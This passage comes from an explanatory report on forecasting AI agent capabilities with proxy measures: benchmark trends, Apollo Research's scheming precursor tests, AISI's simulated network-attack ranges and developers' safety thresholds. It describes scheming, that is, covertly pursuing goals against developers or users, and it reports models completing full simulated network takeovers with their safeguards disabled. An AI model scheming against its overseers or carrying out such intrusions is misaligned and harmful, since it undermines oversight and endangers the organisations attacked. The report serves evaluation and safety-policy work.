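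The errors are in opposite directions because the gap between simple and elaborate agents almost closed. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points, but it was about seven. They had warned that their method ignored recent advances in models that do more computation while answering, so it might be too conservative. Developers also trained newer models to use tools, so the models probably learned to do much of what a good harness used to do for them. Chatbot Arena ratings would show little of this, because voters there mostly judge conversational answers.

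SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from public Python projects, and their fixes are public too. If models saw those fixes in training, their scores were too high, which would mean the 87% forecast was further off than it looks and the 54% forecast was closer.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) introduced a successor to SWE-bench designed to resist contamination, with tasks that can take a professional hours or days. In September 2025, widely used coding models scored below 45% on it, while the leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. This gap doesn't measure contamination, because the new tasks are also much harder.

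According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, developers began to report SWE-Bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified as models neared the ceiling of earlier benchmarks. Such switches make it hard to build a track record of forecasts. Near the ceiling, almost any method will correctly forecast a high score. On the replacement benchmark, forecasters have to wait until enough models have been tested to fit a new curve from ratings to scores.

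### Ranking training runs before tool use appears

Forecasting is harder in the middle of training, when a developer must choose the training recipe that will produce the better agent but the unfinished model may be unable to use tools at all. In *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024) looked for ordinary tests that could stand in for tool use at that stage.

One study started with 42 candidate tests and checked, across 17 pairs of base and chat models, whether models that ranked high on each test also ranked high on T-Eval, a test of tool use. Tests of reasoning and problem-solving matched T-Eval's rankings most closely.

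Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a test responds to real differences between models or mostly to luck. They trained five small models on different data, and three more on the same data in different orders. Scores on a good proxy should vary a lot among the five and little among the three, so they divided the first variance by the second. The reported ratios are uncertain because three models give only a rough idea of the luck involved. The calculation also seems to contain a mistake. For CMNLI, a test of logical inference in Chinese, they report a ratio of 2.9, but their published scores give about 67.

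They settled on six multiple-choice tests as proxies, five of them in Chinese, on subjects such as reading comprehension and idioms. They used a weighted average of the scores to rank five models they had trained themselves. The average put one of the ten possible pairs in the wrong order. Perplexity put four in the wrong order, barely better than the five expected from a random ranking.

But six of those ten pairs were easy to rank. Before finetuning, three of the models had been trained on 500 billion tokens and the other two on 3.6 trillion, so any measure that improves with more training would rank those two above the other three. The remaining four pairs compared models with the same amount of training, and the proxies ranked three of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues had also tried two other ways of choosing and using the proxies, one of which put two pairs in the wrong order and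 the other four.

A follow-up removed this weakness. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, compared six recipes that all used 3.6 trillion tokens. The recipes combined three ways of filtering the training data with two schedules for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They trained models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters on every recipe, which gives 15 pairs at each size. This table shows how many pairs the proxies failed to put in the order of the final T-Eval scores:

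| Tokens read when the proxies were measured | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 trillion | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| 2.4 trillion | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| 3.6 trillion | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The proxies did worse early in training than near the end, but the early errors all came from the learning-rate schedule. The two schedules were identical until late in training, so at 0.5 and 2.4 trillion tokens the runs that differed only in schedule had exactly the same proxy scores. This produced three ties at each size, and the two remaining errors at the smaller size also came from the schedule. The proxies had the three kinds of data in the right order at both sizes after only a seventh of the training. Even at the end of training, validation perplexity put six pairs in the wrong order at the smaller size and eight at the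 larger.

This is good evidence that ordinary tests can rank training data before tool use appears, but no evidence that they can predict the level of success. The small model with the lowest proxy score (46.5) scored 21.9 on T-Eval, and the one with the highest (47.9) scored 23.9. A line through those two points predicts a T-Eval score of about 28 for the lowest-scoring large model, which had a proxy score of 50.9, but its actual score was 56.

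Programming and mathematics tests were among those most closely related to T-Eval, but Zhang and colleagues didn't use them because unfinished models' scores on them are unstable. A test that closely resembles the target is likely to require the same abilities. In that case it will give little early warning, because its scores will become useful only at about the same time as the target's.

### Short tests of what a long task needs

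Evaluators can also design new tests to measure the abilities they think a long task requires. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Brown, Du Toit et al., 2025) tests persistence, dexterity and adaptability with simple computer-generated tasks, and compares agents' results on them with the agents' scores on SWE-bench. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One proxy test that took about ten steps correlated strongly with many tests that take hundreds.

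The forecasts of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest testing more models on more of these tasks. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the typical error is about 31% of the standard deviation of the agents' scores. If that standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the error is about six points, and with a correlation of 0.8 it is 12 points. The correlation is also uncertain when few models are tested. If ten models gave a correlation of 0.95, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99, and with five models, from about 0.42 to almost 1. When several proxies are compared, the best one will usually look better than it is, because some of its lead is luck.

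Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes a less successful attempt. Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the developer or user. In May 2024 it built tests of two abilities it thought scheming would require, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself. It then checked whether the earlier tests would have predicted the later results.

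In one of the precursor tasks, an agent must write an email containing a particular word. A filter garbles the word, and the agent has to notice this and edit the filter's list. In the easy version, the instructions explain the filter and name the file. The medium version includes only a hint, and the hard version includes no hint. The scheming tests also came in three levels of difficulty. Apollo Research ran 22 models 100 times on every test.

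The precursor scores predicted the scheming scores poorly at all three difficulty levels. The easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Apollo Research also looked for thresholds that could serve as an alarm, such as a rule that no model scores above 10% on scheming before it reaches 30% on the precursors. It tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level, but the pairs that missed few models were often nearly trivial, for instance because they applied only to scheming scores above 85%.

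Apollo Research gives two explanations. First, the hard precursor tasks often require a single unexpected insight, such as suspecting that something is altering the model's own output, and even very capable models may not have it. Many models scored zero on these tasks, and scores on them were not generally higher than the scheming scores, but they would need to be higher for the precursor to come first. Second, the scheming tests measure both whether a model can scheme and whether it is inclined to, and a test of ability can't predict inclination.

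The correlations with general capability support this. Apollo Research compared both sets of tests with a published index of models' general intelligence. The index had a correlation of 0.82 with the precursor scores but only 0.41 with the scheming scores, and the latter correlation was not statistically significant. If general capability were the only link between the two sets, their correlation with each other would be the product of these numbers, about 0.34, and the precursors would account for only about 11% of the variation in scheming scores.

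That may also be why the two studies came out so differently. Fixing software issues depends heavily on general capability and hardly at all on inclination, so even an indirect test of general capability will predict it well. Apollo Research had also chosen its precursor tests before it built the scheming tests, so it could not pick the ones that happened to fit. Its analysis still benefited from hindsight. For example, it could see that the easy versions worked best, and it points out that someone making a real forecast would not have known this. It recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

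### When every score rises with time

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each one takes an agent benchmark and a test of recognising national flags. The scores are invented:

| Model | Agent benchmark | Flag test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 22% | 38% |
| 3 | 28% | 51% |
| 4 | 45% | 55% |
| 5 | 52% | 68% |
| 6 | 65% | 74% |

The correlation between the columns is 0.98, higher than for the adaptability test, even though recognising flags has nothing to do with the agent's work. Both scores rise because newer models are better at most things. From one model to the next, the agent score rises by 12, 6, 17, 7 and 13 points, and the flag score by 8, 13, 4, 13 and 6. The correlation between these changes is −0.99, meaning that the flag score rose less when the agent score rose more.

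If six models all improve with time, they provide closer to one piece of evidence that two abilities are connected than six independent pieces, because they mostly show the same thing, that both abilities have gone up. The same problem arises regardless of release date when a comparison includes both small and large models, or models with little and much training, as in the 2024 study of tool use.

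A simple check is whether the proxy forecasts better than release dates do, since a modest error can look like a success without that comparison. A straight line through the first five agent scores, plotted against release date, predicts 63.5% for the sixth model, an error of 1.5 points. A line fitted to the flag scores predicts 60%, an error of five points, and can't make the prediction until the sixth model has taken the flag test. So the forecaster should ignore the flag scores, despite the 0.98.

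Among the studies in this section, the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues comes closest to comparing intermediate measures with release date as predictors of agent performance. One of its six methods predicted scores directly from release date, and the methods that used the principal component or Elo as an intermediate step did better. This supports using intermediate measures. However, the backtest used 38 models' scores on ordinary tests, so it remains uncertain how much better these measures predict agent performance than release date does.

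Comparing models of the same age and size is an even stricter test, because their age then can't predict any difference between them. The follow-up study of tool use compared training recipes this way, and the proxies passed. General tests can fail badly, as with the six models mentioned earlier that had nearly equal MMLU scores but differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. A proxy that could have distinguished those six would be more useful than one with a correlation of 0.95 across several years of models.

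To give advance warning, the proxy also has to change before agent success does. A forecaster can check whether an unusually large rise in the proxy in one generation is followed by an unusually large rise in agent success in the next. Advance warning matters most when the pace of progress changes, as it did when METR's time horizons began to double faster than the old trend implied. A forecast based only on dates will miss such a change until agent scores show it. None of these studies tested whether its proxy would have shown the change sooner.

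## Did counts of completed steps warn that agents would finish a network attack?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, counted how many steps of a simulated network attack agents completed, as a proxy for success at hacking. It tested seven models released over 18 months, and none finished the attack. The count rose a lot, which showed that agents were getting closer. A forecaster who extended the average would have expected the first complete attack one to four years later, but it came after two months.

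### The forecast from February 2026

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and AISI divides the attack on it into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI told agents whether they had finished but gave them no signal of partial progress. The agents therefore had no running count of completed steps to try to increase.

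*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the early results. With a limit of 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed an average of 9.8. The best single run by any model reached 22 steps. All seven models would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure.

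A forecaster in February 2026 could have extended a straight line through the two averages. The count had risen by 8.1 steps in 18 months, or 0.45 a month, so the remaining 22.2 steps would take about 49 months, until March 2030. An exponential curve through the same points doubles about every seven months and reaches all 32 steps after about 12 months, in February 2027.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The earlier of the two forecast dates was ten months too late.

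### Ten times as many tokens

Part of the error comes from the token limit. Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per run, ten times as many as in the averages above. Folkerts and colleagues had already found that the number of completed steps rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens, with no plateau, and that going from 10 to 100 million tokens increased it by up to 59%. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, so Mythos Preview's average of 22 was an improvement of 6 steps at the same limit.

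AISI ran GPT-4o with only 10 million tokens. If more tokens would not have helped it, the forecasts for the larger budget are as follows:

| Average extended from February 2026 | Straight line reaches 32 | Exponential reaches 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million tokens | March 2030 | February 2027 |
| 100 million tokens | October 2027 | August 2026 |

(If the extra tokens would have helped GPT-4o by the full 59%, the last date moves to September 2026.)

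The exponential for the larger budget also gives an average of about 20 steps for April 2026, close to the 22 that AISI measured. A forecaster who had chosen that budget and curve would therefore have predicted the average number of steps quite well but still expected the first success four months too late. The remaining error comes from assuming that agents start to succeed when the average reaches 32.

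### An average of 32 and one complete run

The average number of completed steps reaches 32 only if every run finishes, so a model can succeed for the first time while its average is still well below 32. Mythos Preview's ten runs completed about 220 steps in total. The three finished runs account for 96 of these, and the other seven averaged about 18 each, only two more than the average for Opus 4.6. Someone who read only the failed runs would have seen a slight improvement over Opus 4.6 and missed that Mythos Preview could take over the whole network.

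By May, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview was finishing six runs in ten. McFadyen and colleagues found that its average number of completed steps still levelled off below the maximum of 32 within the 100-million-token limit. A forecaster waiting for the average to reach 32 would therefore have had no warning before the agent began succeeding in most runs.

A better approach is to treat the steps as equally hard and convert the average into a success rate with p^n, as for the 50-step task:

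| Model and token limit | Average steps | Implied p | Predicted success | Runs finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 10 million | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.00004% | 0 of 10 |
| Opus 4.6, 100 million | 16 | 0.953 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, 100 million | 22 | 0.976 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

With this formula, a forecaster in February would have expected Opus 4.6 to finish about 22% of its runs. That was probably too high, since an agent with that success rate has only about a 9% chance of failing ten times in a row. The prediction for Mythos Preview was also high, though chance could easily explain its three successes in ten. Unequal steps would explain why the formula overestimated success.

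As a warning, though, the formula would have been far more useful than the extended average, because it correctly implied that success was very close or already happening. But one network and three models are weak support for the formula, and it failed badly on Vrdoljak and colleagues' programming tasks.

The best run was also a better signal than the average. In February, an agent's best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, and two months later the leading model averaged 22. The best run also reflects the risk more closely when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

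But the best run's step count depends on how many runs there are, and AISI made between five and 15, depending on the model and token limit. The count also doesn't measure how hard the remaining steps are. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack (in April, AISI estimated 20) and about six for the part that the best run completed. At that rate, the last ten steps would take a person about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 for the first 22. The agent had completed 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work, measured in hours. A careful forecaster might have used hours instead of steps, expected a longer wait, and made a less accurate forecast.

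### An earlier sign from shorter tasks

AISI also measures time horizons on a separate set of self-contained hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It mainly reports 80% horizons, which it estimated in November 2025 were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Leaving out any one model gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster pace did not depend on a single model.

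A proxy changed pace before agents completed the network attack, which studies of other benchmarks had not shown, but the change was much too small to predict how well later models would do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Seven months of growth at the faster rate would have raised that to about 45 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, under the same token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six.

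Some of that gap may come from errors in the human times. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, and it had few timings for the six longest. But errors in six estimates could not plausibly explain the difference between 45 minutes and eight hours. The horizon was a leading indicator of the first speed-up, but in the second it moved only at the same time as full success.

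The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so AISI also couldn't tell how much further the newest models would get. It kept the low token limit because success rates without it were so high that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the measurements comparable, but AISI says recent models benefit disproportionately from larger limits. The gap between what the proxy measures and what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model therefore grows with each generation. A link function fitted to older models at 2.5 million tokens will underestimate how often newer ones succeed at 100 million.

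McFadyen and colleagues found that the gains on AISI's short hacking tasks came from newer models solving more of the tasks in at least two of five runs, solving those tasks more consistently, and using fewer tokens. The first two gains were larger on harder tasks. The researchers recommend reporting success over a wide range of token limits and comparing generations of models at matching points.

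### The industrial network

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps. The February count gave forecasters very little evidence. The most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and the best run completed three. These were the first models to complete any steps reliably, so there was no past trend to extend. If the steps were equally hard, an average of 1.3 would imply that about 2% of runs complete all seven.

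Mythos Preview did not complete this range in April, but the newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in three of ten runs in May. The first complete attack came about three months after the first reliable increase in the count of completed steps.

Where the April runs stopped was more informative than the average number of steps completed. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, and warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The Last Ones had just shown that its ability on office networks was improving quickly. This gave forecasters a reason to expect progress on Cooling Tower soon, which the average of one or two steps out of seven did not provide.

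With ten runs, some of these changes could also be luck. On The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint finished six runs and the older one finished three. Two checkpoints with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by at least three runs about a quarter of the time.

### Success by depth on a thousand networks

Two ranges are too few to establish how step counts relate to complete attacks. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RangeBench, a benchmark of 1,148 simulated networks based on 287 different chains of known vulnerabilities. Each network has three objectives that the agent must reach in order, and each model had one run of up to an hour per network. In the main test, the agents were told which services to target and which vulnerabilities those services had.

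The last column of this table shows the success rate you would predict if the second and third objectives were exactly as hard as the first:

| Model | Reached first objective | Reached first two | Reached all three | Predicted from the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63% | 50% | 41% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58% | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 31% | 24% | 9% |

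(For all models except Kimi K3, the middle column follows from the average progress that Jiang and colleagues report.)

Success rates on the first objective rank the models correctly, but cubing those rates gives predictions that are much too low. Agents that get past the first objective are more likely to get past each of the others, probably because failures cluster on certain networks. On The Last Ones, the same kind of formula gave predictions that were too high, so calibrating it on one of these benchmarks would have made its predictions worse on the other.

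The relation between first steps and completed attacks also depends on what the agent knows. Kimi K3, given only an address and an objective, reached the first objective in 46% of runs and all three in 15%. GPT-5.6 Luna, given full information, reached the first about as often (44%) but all three more often (24%). Information about later targets helps an agent most after it has got in, and a count of first steps doesn't measure that benefit.

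All four models already succeed fairly often here, so the study tests whether early steps predict complete attacks, not whether early steps improve before complete attacks do. Jiang and colleagues also counted refusals as failures, so some of the difference between models may come from how willing they are to hack.

### From no successes to every run

After The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

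Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence of a true success rate above about 78%. Twelve failures, if Sol had that many attempts, would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 22%. Even a rise from 22% to 78% would be large. The jump may partly reflect a difference between product lines, since Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line.

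Thesis9 reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A count of completed steps might have shown how close Sol came, but partial progress is harder to define on this range. It has no planted route, so an evaluator can't list the steps of the attack in advance. An evaluator could instead record which of the network's three separate parts (corporate, management and research) an agent controls. But with only three milestones, the record would stay the same for long stretches, even if the agent was making progress.

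Agents may also skip milestones. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that a configuration error in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. If the first milestone had been "controls an outward-facing machine", an agent on its way to complete success could have scored zero on it. Højmark and colleagues found the same weakness in milestones on much easier tasks.

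The token limit mattered again. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its quickest run cost an estimated $50, which is about 22 million tokens at the same price per token. Under the 10-million-token limit used for the averages of 1.7 to 9.8 on The Last Ones, it would probably have failed all 12 runs, in which case an evaluator would have recorded zeros for all three models.

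Cost distinguishes the two successful models, although both have a success rate of 100%. GPT-6 Astra's median success took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours. But nobody can measure the cost of a success until a model succeeds, so this metric is only available after the jump.

The result surprised AISI, even though it already had the step counts, the time horizons and the complete attacks from April and May. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. He gave no date by which AISI expected the range to be solved, so his statement can't be scored like the forecasts above. AISI had spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Thesis9 adds that AISI repeatedly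 revised its forecasts upwards during 2026.

One reason is that none of those measurements were on Zero Energy's scale. AISI considers the new range significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so even a perfect forecast for The Last Ones couldn't be used to predict when agents would complete Zero Energy. The zero and the perfect scores also came from the same new test, which had no earlier series of results to extrapolate.

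Completing a range is only a proxy for attacking a real organisation. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do. Neither range had active defenders to watch for intruders and respond, although Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers. An agent that is easy to detect could therefore finish either range and still fail against a real security team. Zorz adds that the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and ran with one Windows protection turned off. But AISI didn't give the agents human help or the largest possible budget, and it regards the results as a lower limit on what the models can do.

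The configuration error also gave the models more access than AISI intended. They had no login details, but their position was close to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The perfect scores are therefore stronger evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

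## Can developers and regulators rely on a smooth proxy to act in time?

AISI's surprise over Zero Energy did no harm because the network was simulated. A developer surprised in the same way may have a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready. To reduce this risk, developers test a model more thoroughly and start preparing safeguards when its proxy score passes an alert level. Proxies are good enough for this because further tests take fairly few resources and a rising score usually reflects a real improvement. But a score below the alert level can't reliably show how many months a developer has before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic dropped a fixed safety margin from its policy in 2024 because nobody could calculate it with confidence.

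### Setting the alert level

To turn a proxy into a safety rule, a developer first decides what rate of end-to-end success would be dangerous, then sets an alert level on the proxy below that danger level. The gap between the two levels, called the safety buffer, must be wide enough that no model can cross it before the developer has tested again and prepared safeguards.

Suppose that an attack takes 100 equally hard steps, that any error ruins it, and that the developer considers a 10% success rate dangerous. An agent reaches 10% when its per-step failure rate falls to about 2.3%. If failure rates halve every six months, then

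alert failure rate = dangerous failure rate × 2^(T/6)

where T is the number of months the buffer has to cover. With six months between tests and six more to prepare safeguards, T is 12 and the alert failure rate is 9.1%, or a per-step reliability of about 0.91.

An agent at that level completes the attack about once in 14,000 attempts, so no affordable test of full success would give a warning, but a count of completed steps would. If the evaluator runs 35 attempts and stops each one at the first error, the agent tries about 385 steps in total, which is enough to measure its reliability per step to within about three percentage points.

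Closer to the danger level, small errors matter much more:

| Per-step reliability | Success on 100 steps | Time until 10% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.96 | 1.7% | 5 months |
| 0.97 | 4.8% | 2 months |
| 0.98 | 13% | passed a month ago |

Here, 35 attempts measure reliability to within about one percentage point. An evaluator who measures 0.97 would report two months of warning, but the true figure could be five months, or the agent could already be dangerous. Making 140 attempts would halve the margin of error but wouldn't correct a mistaken link function. If the agent can repair half of the errors that the evaluator counts as fatal, its success rate at a measured reliability of 0.97 is about 22%.

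A cautious developer can allow for measurement error by acting as if the true reliability were at the unfavourable end of the range. With 35 attempts, it would have to raise the alarm at a measured reliability of about 0.87, since the true value could then be 0.91. This brings the alarm forward by about three months, and some alarms will be premature.

### METR's example protocol

METR published an early version of such a rule in 2024, in an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm by acting on its own. METR wanted a continuous and "evenly-spaced" metric instead of a single pass-or-fail threshold. Developers could then forecast the metric and express a safety buffer in its units, and outsiders could see how close each developer was to needing stronger safeguards.

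The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, and each level's upper time limit is four times that of the level before. The evaluator averages the agent's success rates within each level and adds the averages to get L. The horizon in hours is H = 4^L / 60. An agent that always succeeds on the first three levels and never on the others has an L of 3 and a horizon of 64 minutes, the upper limit of the third level. Each level keeps the same weight when evaluators add tasks to it, so they can improve the test without resetting every alert threshold.

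METR illustrated the score with some invented agents, including these two:

| Task length | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 97% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 95% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 85% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 70% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Horizon | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

Agent A has the longer horizon, but agent B may be more dangerous. METR's example of a task at the top level is to find a vulnerability in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. Agent A never completes tasks of that length, while agent B completes one in five. An alert level of four hours would flag agent A but not agent B. However, METR told evaluators to check that success falls with difficulty roughly as expected, and not to let a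 few tasks dominate the score.

The developer then adjusts the score for planned scaling and for improvements in prompting and tools, and compares the result with its thresholds. METR offered only one threshold of its own, which it called very conservative. It thought the risk of catastrophe was unlikely to exceed 0.1% if the model's horizon was below one hour, even after the developer scaled the model up another fourfold. By March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour on METR's newer measure, which it calculates differently. So developers could use this threshold to clear the leading models for only a year or so.

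METR had expected its protocol to need replacing. It advised developers who crossed an early threshold to pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. It also warned that developers would be under pressure to design the new tests to give the result they wanted.

### What the companies' frameworks provide

Of the three largest American developers, Google DeepMind has the rule closest to METR's design. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company uses early-warning evaluations to measure how close a model is to each level, and sets alert thresholds to flag models that may reach one before the next full assessment.

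Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run these tests often enough to get a warning before a model reached a critical level. The 2026 version requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version of the model has improved enough to undermine the case for its safety. The company may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if progress is too fast for the buffer. It also added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, with lighter requirements.

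The framework's rules for alert thresholds contain no numbers. When a model reaches a threshold, the company may decide that the model is still far from the critical level and raise the threshold. This is sensible if the alarm was false, but outsiders can't tell whether the company is correcting a false alarm or moving an inconvenient limit. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the update, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

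Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold scaling buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. A year later, the company replaced this buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the buffer's size confidently. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

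Anthropic's current policy does not specify tests in advance. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months and argues its case for each threshold from the evidence it has. For automated AI research, the policy suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder safeguards might be sensible. These would serve as alert levels, but the policy does not set them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in August 2026, uses automated tests as proxies. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level. A model that passes this threshold may get slower and more expensive tests, such as trials with human experts. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. *OpenAI rewrote its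 Preparedness Framework* criticizes the document for not discussing the capability tests in any detail.

The framework also names an agent that outperforms human research scientists as a "leading indicator" for Critical, its highest level of AI self-improvement. But such an agent already counts as Critical, so the indicator gives no advance warning of that level. It precedes only the other sign OpenAI lists, a fivefold speed-up in research lasting several months.

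In August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra, an unreleased model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced this the next day, 7 August, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the pace of its model development to new safeguards. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached Critical. OpenAI released the model later that month as GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026).

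The alarm was correct and came before release, and OpenAI acted on it quickly. But the model that set it off had already crossed the threshold, and a buffer is supposed to make an earlier model set off the alarm. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. The timing matters because the framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as after release.

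These weaknesses also affect regulators. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A regulator can check whether a developer ran its tests and published the results. But without a stated buffer, it has no figure to check the developer's judgement against.

### The argument over relying on proxies

The best argument for proxies is that waiting for a first success is worse. In the 100-step example, an agent that has just reached the danger level could still fail all 20 full attempts. Proxies are also cheap compared with training. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. An evaluator can commit to the test and the alert level in advance, and an outsider can repeat the measurement.

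*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues against the idea of an evenly spaced capability metric. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a unit of capability with that property. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. On some tasks only the last fraction of a percent matters, while on others, such as making scientific breakthroughs, even occasional success would be transformative.

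More elaborate measures have the same problem. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks and assumes that the same S-shaped curve relates capability to score on every one. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is a gain of one unit of capability and going from 27% to 88% is a gain of three, but the sizes of these gains come from the assumed curve. The index has risen in a fairly straight line while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially, and the essay argues that the two show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. If each hour of time horizon counted as one unit of capability, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it.

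A defender of proxies can reply that an alarm doesn't need a scale with equal units. If better agents always score higher, an alarm set at a per-step reliability of 0.91 goes off for the same agents whether the evaluator reports that reliability as a failure rate, a logarithm or a success rate on the whole attack.

This answers the objection for the alarm but not for the buffer, because the developer also has to predict how long the next stretch will take. Suppose an agent's horizon goes from one hour to two and then four in successive half-years, and the danger level is 32 hours. The developer has a year and a half if the horizon keeps doubling, but seven years if it keeps growing by two hours each half-year. The forecast therefore depends on whether the developer extrapolates on a logarithmic or a linear scale, and only a record of past forecasts can show which is better. Even a good record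 can mislead. When the doubling time of METR's horizons fell from seven months to 3.6, a buffer meant to last a year would have lasted about six months.

Better tools or prompts can also use up a buffer without a new model. In the 100-step example, a harness that catches half of the agent's errors reduces errors as much as six months of progress, and someone could release it the day after the test. To account for this, OpenAI tests with the best tools available and treats the result as a lower bound on what others might achieve, while METR asks whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the score. These precautions help with known techniques, but the buffer also has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. Tests can miss known techniques too. When Anthropic reviewed its own tests in 2024, it found that some had left out basic methods such as taking the best of several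 attempts.

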